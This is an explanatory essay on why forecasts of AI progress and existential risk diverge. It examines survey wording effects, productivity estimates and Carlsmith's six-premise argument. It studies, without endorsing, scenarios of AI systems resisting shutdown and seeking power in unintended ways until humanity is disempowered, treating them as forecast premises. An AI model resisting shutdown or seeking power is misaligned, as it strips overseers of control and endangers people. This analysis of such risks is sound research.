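# Why AI forecasts differ: separating models, inputs, background priors and values

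## What can lie behind two different AI forecasts?

An AI forecast is a statement, usually a probability or a date, about what artificial intelligence will do or when it will do it. Governments, companies and researchers plan around such forecasts, but informed people give very different ones. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes two groups of eleven people who spent eight weeks in the spring of 2023 debating whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. At the end, the median forecast was 20% in the "concerned" group and 0.12% in the "skeptic" group. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population stays under one million for at least a million years.

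Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. That record comes mostly from geopolitical questions with answers due within two years. In one large project, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Nobody has a comparable record for questions about 2100. Other studies use expert panels, whose members work in or study the field, or public samples, which pollsters draw to resemble a whole population.

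### Six sources of a gap

The simplest explanation for two different forecasts is that the forecasters interpreted the question differently. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example "Will an AI resist being shut down?" Someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a system holding out against a powerful government, while someone who doesn't may picture a harmless incident that technically meets the criteria. If a researcher then asks how much a "yes" would worry them, they will give very different answers, even though both might react the same way to the same event.

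People who interpret a question the same way may still use different inputs. Inputs are the numbers or factual assumptions that go into a model, such as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030.

They may also differ in framework, meaning the model of which causes count, how they combine, and which past cases are relevant. One concerned participant in the 2023 study noticed that skeptics tended to multiply the chances of all the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, whereas the concerned multiplied the chances of all the things that must go right for it to survive. This choice can outweigh everything else. With five independent steps, each at even odds, the first method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second gives 97%.

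A background prior is a general expectation that someone holds before looking at the evidence about AI. The skeptics relied somewhat on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents after humans appeared.

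Value judgements are views about what is good or bad, or about which error is worse. Strictly, they do not belong in a probability, but they can still influence one. A forecaster who thinks a missed warning is much worse than a false alarm may give a higher number. Value judgements can also be stated alongside a forecast and mistaken for part of it. One skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying. These two skeptics might agree with the concerned group on policy, whatever their probabilities.

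The remaining source of difference is noise, meaning variation in answers that doesn't reflect a settled difference of belief. People mistype, get tired, or produce another figure on another day. One skeptic's forecast rose during the study only because the original entry contained a typo. A more troubling case involved a question about whether, before 2030, there would be two separate events in which AIs kill large and increasing numbers of people. After about ten minutes on the question, concerned participants treated a "yes" as one of the most alarming signs on the list. After about an hour, the median participant in that group expected a "yes" to *lower* their estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe. Some of that change presumably came from better thinking, but the reversal also shows that the estimates weren't firm.

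### Three invented forecasters

Suppose that A and B both reason that AI can cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 only if powerful AI exists by then. Both therefore multiply two probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe given powerful AI)

A: 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%

B: 0.9 × 0.002 = 0.18%

A and B use the same framework but differ in one input, the second number. That difference alone makes A's answer a hundred times B's. If B used A's figure of 0.2, B would also get 18%.

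C doesn't multiply probabilities, because C thinks nobody can estimate the chance of "catastrophe given powerful AI". C starts instead from how rarely species or civilisations end. If C estimates one such ending every 100,000 years for a species as numerous and widespread as ours, the risk over the 75 years or so to 2100 is 0.075%. C then doubles this to 0.15% because AI is new.

B and C now give similar forecasts, but they reach them in different ways. If all three learn that powerful AI is certain to arrive by 2035, A moves to 20% and B to 0.2%, while C stays at 0.15%, because C's calculation doesn't use the arrival date of AI or any other number that A or B could supply. To change C's forecast, someone would have to argue for a different comparison, perhaps with large mammals after humans arrived instead of with species in general. Two forecasts can therefore be nearly the same while the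 frameworks behind them have little in common, and a survey that collected only the final percentages would miss this.

Like A and B, the real groups gave similar probabilities for powerful AI by 2100, defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median was 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. If we calculate the groups' forecasts the way A and B calculate theirs, nearly all of the gap between the groups has to come from the second factor.

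### When an input is a prior in disguise

Nobody has observed a world with powerful AI, let alone enough such worlds to count the catastrophes, so B's 0.002 can't be an observed frequency. B may have chosen a number small enough to match a feeling that societies adapt, that the world changes slowly and that predictions of doom usually fail. In that case, 0.002 is formally an input but actually expresses B's background prior.

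A standard formula from Bayesian statistics (the theory of how to revise probabilities as evidence comes in) makes the point more exactly. A forecaster starts from an estimate *m*, held as firmly as *k* past observations would justify, and then sees *n* real cases, of which *s* end badly. The revised estimate is

(*k* × *m* + *s*) / (*k* + *n*)

If A starts at 0.2 and B at 0.002, both with *k* = 10, their estimates will be within 0.2 percentage points of each other after 1,000 shared cases, whatever the cases show. With no cases, *n* and *s* are zero and the formula gives back *m*, so A and B remain 19.8 points apart. Forecasters have plenty of data on some inputs to AI forecasts, such as the past price of computing power, but they have no past cases from which to estimate the chance of catastrophe given powerful AI.

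This creates an identification problem, because the same observations fit two explanations and give no basis for choosing between them. An analyst who takes B's 0.002 at face value will attribute the entire gap between A and B to inputs, while one who asks B where the figure came from will attribute it to background priors. Neither has made a mistake. A variance decomposition, which splits the total spread of forecasts into parts that add up, therefore depends on how the analyst separates inputs from priors.

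Verbal arguments about AI, like numerical forecasts, can differ for several reasons. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, then compared optimists with pessimists in pairs. It labelled each disagreement as causal, forecast, factual, definitional or evaluative, and separated root disagreements from derivative ones, which would disappear if the root were settled. On existential risk, 40.1% of the root disagreements were causal, 25.7% were forecasts, 19.0% were factual and 11.1% were evaluative, which leaves about 4% for definitions.

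These labels roughly match the sources above. Causal premises belong mostly to frameworks, forecasts and facts to inputs, definitions to the reading of the question, and evaluations to value judgements. No label covers noise, which a transcript of one conversation could hardly reveal, or background priors, which have to be classified under other labels. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher on the optimistic side, argued on the podcast that throughout history countermeasures have emerged whenever technology broke new ground. Koçak and colleagues classify this as a factual premise, but it could equally be a background prior about how the world usually goes. Moving such premises into a new category would change the percentages even though the speakers' arguments stayed the same. The low share of evaluative premises seems somewhat more reliable, because the language models also supplied premises that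 speakers had left unstated, and evaluative premises were the kind most often left out. Even so, it describes what podcast guests argued in public, which may differ from what convinced them in private.

### Should honest disagreement survive discussion?

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) shows that two people must have the same estimate, even if they have quite different evidence, when three conditions hold. First, they share a common prior, meaning that before either learns anything they assign the same probabilities to everything. Second, they each revise those probabilities by the rules of probability. Third, their resulting estimates are common knowledge: each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

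Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people begin by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and each sees one private toss. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees tails puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, one exchange may not be enough, because 2/3 could reflect one toss or several, but further rounds will still lead them to the same figure.

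The proof starts with the set of all situations that remain possible given what is common knowledge. The first person's estimate is *p* in every one of them, so the average weighted by the prior is also *p*. Likewise, the second person's average is *q*. But both averages are the probability of the same event within the same set of situations, and the two people share a prior, so *p* = *q*.

Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Aumann gives an example in which one person says 1/2, another says 1/3, and each knows the other's figure. Their estimates still differ because the second person cannot be sure that the first knows the second's figure.

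Lack of time is probably not what keeps real people from agreeing. Aaronson expected to find that it was, but *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two of Aumann's ideal reasoners can, with high probability, come within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. For a tolerance of one percentage point, that is about 10,000 bits, ignoring constants, or roughly two hundred words of plain text. But ideal reasoners would talk to each other in a way that real people don't, and that the two groups in 2023 certainly didn't. If Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5% and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90%, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be, on average, 90%.

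When a disagreement persists, at least one of the theorem's conditions has failed, but we cannot tell which from the disagreement alone. The two people may have started from different priors. They may lack common knowledge of each other's estimates, perhaps because each doubts the other's honesty. One of them may be reasoning badly, or may suspect the other of it. Aumann observed that people who respect each other's acumen can still attribute systematic biases to each other. Rosenberg and colleagues saw something similar, since neither of their groups trusted the other's reasoning enough to update much on its opinions.

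Lasting disagreement among reasonable people does not prove that their priors differ. In 1995 the economist Stephen Morris set out the argument that it does, but Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* shows that this doesn't follow. Besides a shared prior, Aumann's proof tacitly assumes that the two people have common knowledge of which prior they share and of the fact that each revises it correctly. Lederman constructs cases in which people share a prior, revise it correctly and have common knowledge of each other's estimates, yet still disagree because they lack common knowledge of one of those two facts.

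Whether rational people ought to share a prior is a separate dispute. The game theorist John Harsanyi held that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. If Harsanyi was right, the difference between A's 0.2 and B's 0.002 must come from a mistake or from information that one of them lacks, and patiently comparing notes should reduce it. But Aumann conceded that if priors can differ innately, reconciling the two estimates no longer makes sense as a way of pooling information. A has reason to move towards 0.002 if B's estimate reflects evidence that A has never seen, but much less reason if it reflects only B's prior.

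## How much of the spread comes from the wording of the question?

Unlike the invented forecasters A and B, real forecasters often give different numbers depending on how they are asked. Elicitation is the procedure researchers use to ask people for their beliefs, including the wording, answer format, any incentives and question order. Two surveys that elicit beliefs differently can get different results from people who believe the same things. Analysts have to remove the spread this causes before they attribute the rest to priors.

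The cleanest way to measure the effect of wording is to split one group at random and ask each half the question differently. The halves hold the same beliefs on average, so a large difference in their answers must come from how the question was asked. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has built such splits into its surveys of machine-learning researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, answered by 2,778 authors from six leading AI venues. The organisers ran another round in 2024 and promised the results soon in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, but 2023 appears to be the latest round with published results. Forecasts from 2023 are old by the standards of AI, but the comparisons between random halves are less dated because they show how people respond to questions.

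### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

For each milestone, half of the respondents gave the number of years until it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 and usually 50 years. Both formats give points on the same curve, the probability over time that the milestone has happened, so someone with a settled view would give the same curve either way.

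Respondents gave different forecasts for when machines will outperform people at every task, depending on the question format. Those who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put even odds at 17 years, while those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put them at 34. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally in a combined forecast. The 17-year difference is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Anyone comparing a fixed-years survey from one year with a fixed-probabilities survey from another could easily mistake the effect of the format for a change in respondents' views.

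*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the same data and shows how much the question format changes the typical forecast. Among people given fixed years, the median forecast was a 50% chance that retail sales work would be automated by 2043. Among those given fixed probabilities, about 85% of answers were earlier than that.

### Every task and every occupation

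A larger gap separates the forecasts for two events that ought to be nearly the same. AI Impacts asked one random group about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked another group about "full automation of labor", which arrives when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. The combined forecasts give a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

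These dates are in the wrong order. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, and it could come earlier, since some tasks aren't part of any occupation. To put it later, a forecaster has to believe that doing a job requires something beyond its tasks that isn't itself a task, which is a weak justification for a gap of 69 years.

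The gap doesn't come from the way researchers combined the answers. Adamczewski's tabulation of the raw medians shows it under both formats:

| Question | Median answer for every task | Median answer for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
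| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations without settling on one. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, but this would explain most of the gap only if respondents expected a great deal of disruption. The occupations question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a specific job that is hard to automate may make full automation seem more remote. People may also picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or they may consider what employers would adopt instead of what is feasible.

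A third method gives a date close to the one for tasks. In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report how far respondents thought their own area had moved towards human-level performance since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach that level in 19 years. The direct questions gave 24 years for every task and 93 for every occupation.

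People who rely on the survey rarely see both dates. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite it and found seven that reported at least one of the two forecasts. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. Adamczewski prefers to pool the two questions, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Pooling stops readers from picking the date they like, but it also makes differences caused by the question look like disagreement between experts. In the pooled data, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%, and some of them would have agreed if they had received the same question. Adamczewski accepts that a purist might call expert opinion on this "undefined or unstable" instead of divided.

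### Very small probabilities

The answer format can affect estimates of extinction risk far more. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked members of the public how likely humans are to go extinct by 2100. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 30 million, lower by a factor of 1.5 million. For extinction caused by AI, Grace and colleagues describe FRI's two results as differing by a factor of almost a million.

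Most people answer percentage questions in whole numbers, so their lowest answer above zero is 1%. On a 1-in-X scale, they can make the probability ten times smaller by typing another zero, and there is no obvious place to stop. The lightning example also gives them a reference point, since anyone who thinks extinction is less likely than death by lightning has to answer below 1 in 300,000. FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell from this experiment how much each contributed.

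AI Impacts doubts that the effect undermines its own results, in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Someone who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would write 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave somewhat higher probabilities than those who hadn't. We'd expect the opposite if reflection brought tiny probabilities to mind. These are good reasons not to apply a millionfold correction to experts' answers. They don't show which of the public's two medians is closer to what the public believes, and many respondents may have had no figure in mind until FRI asked for one.

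Changing the wording while keeping the percentage scale had a much smaller effect. AI Impacts divided its 2023 respondents among three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% when the cause was "future AI advances", and still 5% when the question added a limit of 100 years. It was 10% when the cause was human inability to control advanced AI. This ordering is also illogical, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction, but the medians differ only by a factor of two.

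### A share of experts mistaken for a probability

In 2025, FRI misreported a forecast by describing a different question from the one it had asked. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a regular survey of more than 300 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. FRI described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, say each scenario best matched what had happened. The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which FRI first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

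Outside readers objected that a share of people is not the probability of an event. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a probability *p*, expects a share *a* of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and expects a share *b* to choose it even if it doesn't. The share that this forecaster should expect is

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

An answer of 23% corresponds to a *p* of about 11% if *a* is 90% and *b* is 15%, but to a *p* of about 38% if *a* is 60% and *b* is zero. The answer is certain to equal *p* only if the forecaster expects the panel to be unanimous and right.

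The readers also objected that a scenario can be the best match of the three without coming true. Even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists who expected less than that still had to divide 100% among three scenarios that seemed too fast to them.

FRI revised its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. FRI asked indirectly because it can score forecasts of a vote in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". This was one of 18 questions, and FRI replied, fairly, that each of the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. But the revision could only correct the description of the data. The question ran to three and a half pages, nearly all of them about the scenarios, and at least one respondent later admitted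 to mistakenly answering the simpler question of how likely the rapid scenario was. Nobody knows how many others did the same, so the 23% may mix probabilities with predicted vote shares in any proportion.

### Who replies

Surveys with identical wording can still differ because different people reply. Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. If people worried about AI were more likely to respond, the results would overstate the concern in the field.

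AI Impacts has an interest in the answer, but its checks are fairly convincing. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because extinction was mentioned. The most convincing check used respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. They had the least reason to join out of concern, and their median for extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

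The respondents did differ from the non-respondents in other ways. Grace and colleagues compared samples of both groups and found that people who worked in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Highly cited researchers were also less likely to reply. An earlier survey of machine-learning researchers, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), had a similar imbalance. The shortage of industry respondents probably matters little for estimates of extinction risk, because the median was 5% in both industry and academia. Comparisons like these can't detect a difference in opinion between people who replied and people with the same job, record and interest in the subject who didn't.

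### When everyone gets the same question

How a survey asks its questions can explain much of why its estimates are higher or lower than another's. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, a survey of researchers conducted in 2019, the median probability of "extremely bad" outcomes from high-level machine intelligence was 2%, whereas AI Impacts' surveys found 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2019 survey reworded many of the questions, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) points out, so its lower figure is not good evidence that researchers became less worried and then more worried again.

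Wording can't explain why people disagree when they receive the same question in the same format. Among researchers who estimated the number of years until a 50% chance of machines doing every task, the 15th-percentile answer was 7 years and the 85th was 50. For machines doing every occupation, the answers were 20 and 200 years. These ranges span 43 and 180 years, compared with gaps of 17 and 69 years from changing the format and the event.

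Some of the remaining spread is noise. In a 2026 study reported by the trade publication PPC Land, Libby Jenke and Gary King collected evidence from 59 surveys. About 23% of respondents gave a different answer when asked the same question twice in one survey, and better wording barely reduced that share. These were general surveys, and AI forecasts may be more or less stable. Random changes like these widen the spread within a group but do little to separate the medians of two groups.

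Group medians differ even on identical questions. In FRI's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%. The question itself could create such a gap only if it affected the two groups differently. That could happen if they interpret it differently, or if superforecasters are more used to small probabilities and write 0.3% where an AI expert would round up to 1%. Rounding might explain part of an eightfold gap. It can hardly explain the gap between 20% and 0.12% in the 2023 debate, where both groups worked from the same definition for eight weeks and 20% is far from the bottom of the scale.

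## How far apart can people get with one model and different inputs?

When people share an equation, as the invented forecasters A and B did, inputs are the easiest source of disagreement to trace. Economists who forecast AI's effect on productivity come close to sharing one, and so do the reviewers of a well-known argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

### Four numbers for productivity

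Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates how much AI will add over ten years to total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Acemoglu, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2024, had circulated a draft in April of that year. The formula is short:

TFP gain = GDP share of affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

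This is a version of Hulten's theorem. When one part of the economy becomes slightly cheaper to run, the gain to the whole economy is the percentage saved times that part's share of GDP. If AI made tasks worth 5% of GDP 10% cheaper, the gain would be 0.5%.

Acemoglu splits each factor in two. The share of affected tasks is the share exposed to AI times the fraction of those for which using AI would pay. The cost saving is the saving on labour times labour's share of the cost. With Acemoglu's inputs this gives

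0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.7%

That is about 0.07 percentage points a year over ten years. The draft put the total at 0.71%, then lowered it to less than 0.55% because many of the remaining tasks will probably be harder for AI than the ones studied so far. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about the draft, warned readers not to mistake the ten-year total for an annual gain and said that 0.71 points a year would have been plausible.

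Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula as Acemoglu, but their central estimate is 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times his.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP share of tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 3.02 |
| Fraction of those for which AI would pay | 23% | 50% | 2.17 |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.48 |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 1.00 |
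| Gain in TFP growth, points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 9.70 |

Most of the difference between the two forecasts comes from their exposure figures, which differ partly because the underlying studies define "exposed" differently. Acemoglu's 19.9% comes from a study that classified tasks by whether a language model could make them much faster. Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from a study based on the abilities people use at work. That study also counted tasks without weighting them by their share of GDP, so Aghion and Bunel have to assume that exposed tasks aren't concentrated in a few sectors.

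The dispute over the second input is closer to an ordinary factual one. The 23% is the fraction of computer-vision tasks for which using AI would be profitable at current costs. Aghion and Bunel object that costs will fall. If computing costs fall by 22% a year, as they had in the years before their paper, the fraction reaches about 50% within a decade, or about 80% if they fall by 50% a year. The third input depends on which experiments to include. Acemoglu averages the results of two studies, one of customer-service staff and one of professional writing tasks. He leaves out a study of programmers, which found a gain of 56%, because he considers its task too narrow, while Aghion and Bunel include it.

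Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 points a year with every input at its lowest plausible value and 1.24 with every input at its highest. Acemoglu's result is therefore at the bottom of their range.

Aghion and Bunel also make a second estimate that doesn't use the formula. If AI raises productivity growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, the gain is 1.3 percentage points a year. If it matches digital technology in the United States around 2000, the gain is 0.8. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises their result as 0.5 to 1.3 points depending on assumptions about adoption and tasks, but the 1.3 appears to come from the electricity comparison. Attributing that whole range to different inputs would therefore mix two methods. *Ignore the doomsayers*, a later newspaper article by Aghion and Bunel, repeats the 2024 estimates and keeps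 the two methods separate.

### Growth that the formula can't produce

Other economists consider far larger effects. Anton Korinek's scenarios reach growth of 18% a year. In *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, Shenk (2026) calls this 25 times Acemoglu's estimate, but that compares an annual rate with a ten-year total. The annual rates differ by a factor of about 250.

Shenk traces this gap mainly to a disagreement about which tasks AI can do. Acemoglu expects AI to struggle with tasks that depend on context and have no clear measure of success, such as diagnosing a cough, while Korinek expects it to manage them eventually. No inputs to Acemoglu's formula could close the gap, however. Even if AI could do every task, was always profitable to use and cut labour costs to zero, the formula would give 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.57, a gain of 57% over ten years. Growth of 18% a year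 would make the economy more than five times as large in the same period. Hulten's theorem is also an approximation for small changes, so it would stop applying long before changes got that large.

Korinek's larger numbers require a different equation. In Acemoglu's, a cost saving this year has no effect on how many tasks AI can do next year. In the models that Karger and colleagues place at the optimistic end, AI automates both production and research. Extra output pays for more machines, which can do the work of people, so a shortage of workers no longer holds back growth. Some of those machines do research, and their discoveries raise output again. The number of human researchers can't grow much faster than the population, but research done by AI can grow as fast as computing power, so economic growth speeds up unless new ideas become harder to find at least as quickly as research grows.

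Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who reviewed the arguments for such "explosive growth", put the odds of it at roughly 50% by 2100 if someone builds AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. They would gain little from comparing exposure estimates with Acemoglu, because their forecast depends mostly on feedback that his equation leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes this omission its main criticism, and argues that even a modest shift towards research that relies on computing could double productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel also leave out automated research, but describe their estimate as a lower bound for that reason.

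A model can use a different equation from Acemoglu's without including automated research. In Jones and Tonetti's growth model, a firm gives a task to a machine once the machine costs the same as the worker, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because machines keep improving faster than people do. Acemoglu's formula instead treats the saving on each task as a fixed number.

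### Six premises for catastrophe

The second case covers a much wider range of answers. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

1. Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan, that understand how power over people works, and that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring power, such as science or military strategy.
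2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (in 2021 dollars).
5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
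6. Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe, which here means an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically have.

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 5%. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Carlsmith worked at the time, asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities on the same premises. The overall estimates in the twelve public reviews run from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with half of them between 0.5% and 12%.

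Open Philanthropy also paid $231,000 to Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, for a similar review. Twenty-one superforecasters answered separately, challenged each other's views on a shared platform, and then gave final answers in May 2023. The table compares their median answers with the answers of Carlsmith and three reviewers: Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel and the philosopher David Thorstad.

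| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Garfinkel | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 85% | 30% | 75% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 100% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 90% | 15% | 0.1% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 95% | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 30% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 75% | 98% | 40% |
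| Product | 5% | 69% | 0.4% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |

Soares's product is about three million times Thorstad's, although both used the same six premises. Most of the difference comes from two premises. Soares's answer is 900 times Thorstad's on alignment difficulty and 190 times on disempowerment. Thorstad wanted a stronger argument for the claim that AI systems with many different goals would all seek power. Thorstad's later *What power-seeking theorems do not show* criticises attempts to prove that claim mathematically.

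### Dividing up the gap

Because each forecast is a product, its logarithm is a sum, and so is the logarithm of the ratio between two forecasts. This gives an exact way to divide a gap between premises. Carlsmith's product is 12.7 times Garfinkel's. In base-10 logarithms, with one term for each premise in order,

log 12.7 = 0.34 + 0.00 + 0.43 + 0.11 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 1.10

The first term is the logarithm of 65/30, the second is the logarithm of 80/80, and so on. Alignment difficulty accounts for 0.43 of the 1.10, or 39% of the gap, and timelines account for 30%. The last three premises split the rest fairly evenly. In the productivity case, the same method attributes 49% of the gap to exposure, 34% to whether AI would pay and 17% to labour savings.

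Measuring each input's effect in percentage points would be less satisfactory, because the result would depend on the order in which the inputs are changed. If Garfinkel adopted Carlsmith's timelines and kept everything else, the forecast would rise by about half a point. If Garfinkel adopted the other five numbers first, changing the timelines would add nearly three points. In both cases, changing the timelines multiplies the forecast by 2.17. The drawback of using logarithms is that the difference between 0.1% and 1% counts as much as the difference between 10% and 100%.

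The gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters divides up differently. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith on the first three premises, which by itself would have made their forecast 2.0 times as high as Carlsmith's. On the last three, they were so much less worried that their overall forecast was 25 times lower. Disempowerment contributes 65% of the net gap, high-impact failures 30%, catastrophe 27% and the first three premises −22%. To persuade the superforecasters, Carlsmith would have to argue about whether people could contain a failure that had already done a trillion dollars of damage, since more evidence that alignment is hard would help little.

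One of these inputs, the sixth premise, is more a value judgement than a forecast. Whether permanent loss of power would be a catastrophe depends partly on what AI systems would do with the future, but also on how good or bad that future would be. One reviewer thought the AI systems' values might turn out better than ours. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), Carlsmith calls this premise substantially a matter of philosophy and ethics. On that view, up to about a quarter of the net gap with the superforecasters comes from a value judgement that looks like a forecast. Without the premise, Carlsmith's probability is still about ten times theirs.

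The superforecasters' median for the overall risk was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. These can differ because a group's median overall estimate need not equal the product of its medians for the premises. Suppose one person gives two premises probabilities of 20% and 90%, another gives 90% and 20%, and a third gives 20% and 20%. Their products are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. But the median for each premise is 20%, and those medians multiply to 4%. The division into premises is therefore exact for two people but only suggestive for a group.

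The individual inputs aren't very firm either. Reviewers filled in a form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, that called for rough subjective probabilities of imprecisely defined claims. Carlsmith's central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% "depending on my mood" and on which considerations came to mind. That tenfold range is nearly as wide as the gap between Carlsmith and Garfinkel, but much smaller than the gap between Soares and Thorstad.

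### Does a longer list give a smaller answer?

Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives the right answer only if each one assumes that all the earlier premises are true. This is hard, because whatever made the early premises true may also make the later ones likely. Suppose the world is either careful or careless about AI, with equal odds. A careful world has a 10% chance of failing at each safety step, and a careless one has a 90% chance. Before anything happens, every step has a 50% chance of failing. Multiplying the four 50% chances gives 6%, but the true chance that all four steps fail is 33%, because a first failure is strong evidence that the world is careless.

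Soares makes this objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). He argues that people like to sound reasonably uncertain, so they tend to give each step a probability near 50%. An argument with *n* steps then gets a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever its subject. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. Soares found a small effect of this kind in his own answers, which came to 77% on a three-premise version of the argument and about 69% on a six-premise version.

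Soares also objects to treating catastrophe, rather than survival, as the outcome that requires a long list of conditions. The two groups in the 2023 debate also tended to differ on this choice. One could instead say that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and competently. Moderate probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions would then imply a 22.5% chance of survival.

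Carlsmith anticipated part of this. He warns that people may fail to imagine the earlier premises being true, and may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. He also concedes that catastrophe could happen even if some premises are false, for instance if someone builds dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. But a short list can also mislead, because it hides how many separate things have to happen. In the appendix, Carlsmith compresses the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again gets about 5%. This is weak evidence against the bias, since he already knew the six-premise answer and admits to being used to it.

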